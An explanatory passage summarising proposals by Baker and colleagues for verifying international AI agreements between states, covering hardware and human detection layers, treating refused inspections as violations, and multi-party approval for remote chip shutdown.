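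Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 66% of the time. But how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and a state can threaten its own whistleblowers.

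Baker and colleagues suggest treating a state's refusal of an inspection as a violation in itself and presuming that the state has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This removes the advantage of hiding evidence, provided the agreement clearly specifies what inspectors may ask for. Otherwise a state could demand its rival's military secrets and call the refusal proof of cheating.

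Some of the hardware that detects a violation could also switch off the chips involved. This would make enforcement fast, but whoever controlled the switch could use it against a rival that had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, although this could let a violator's ally block the penalty.
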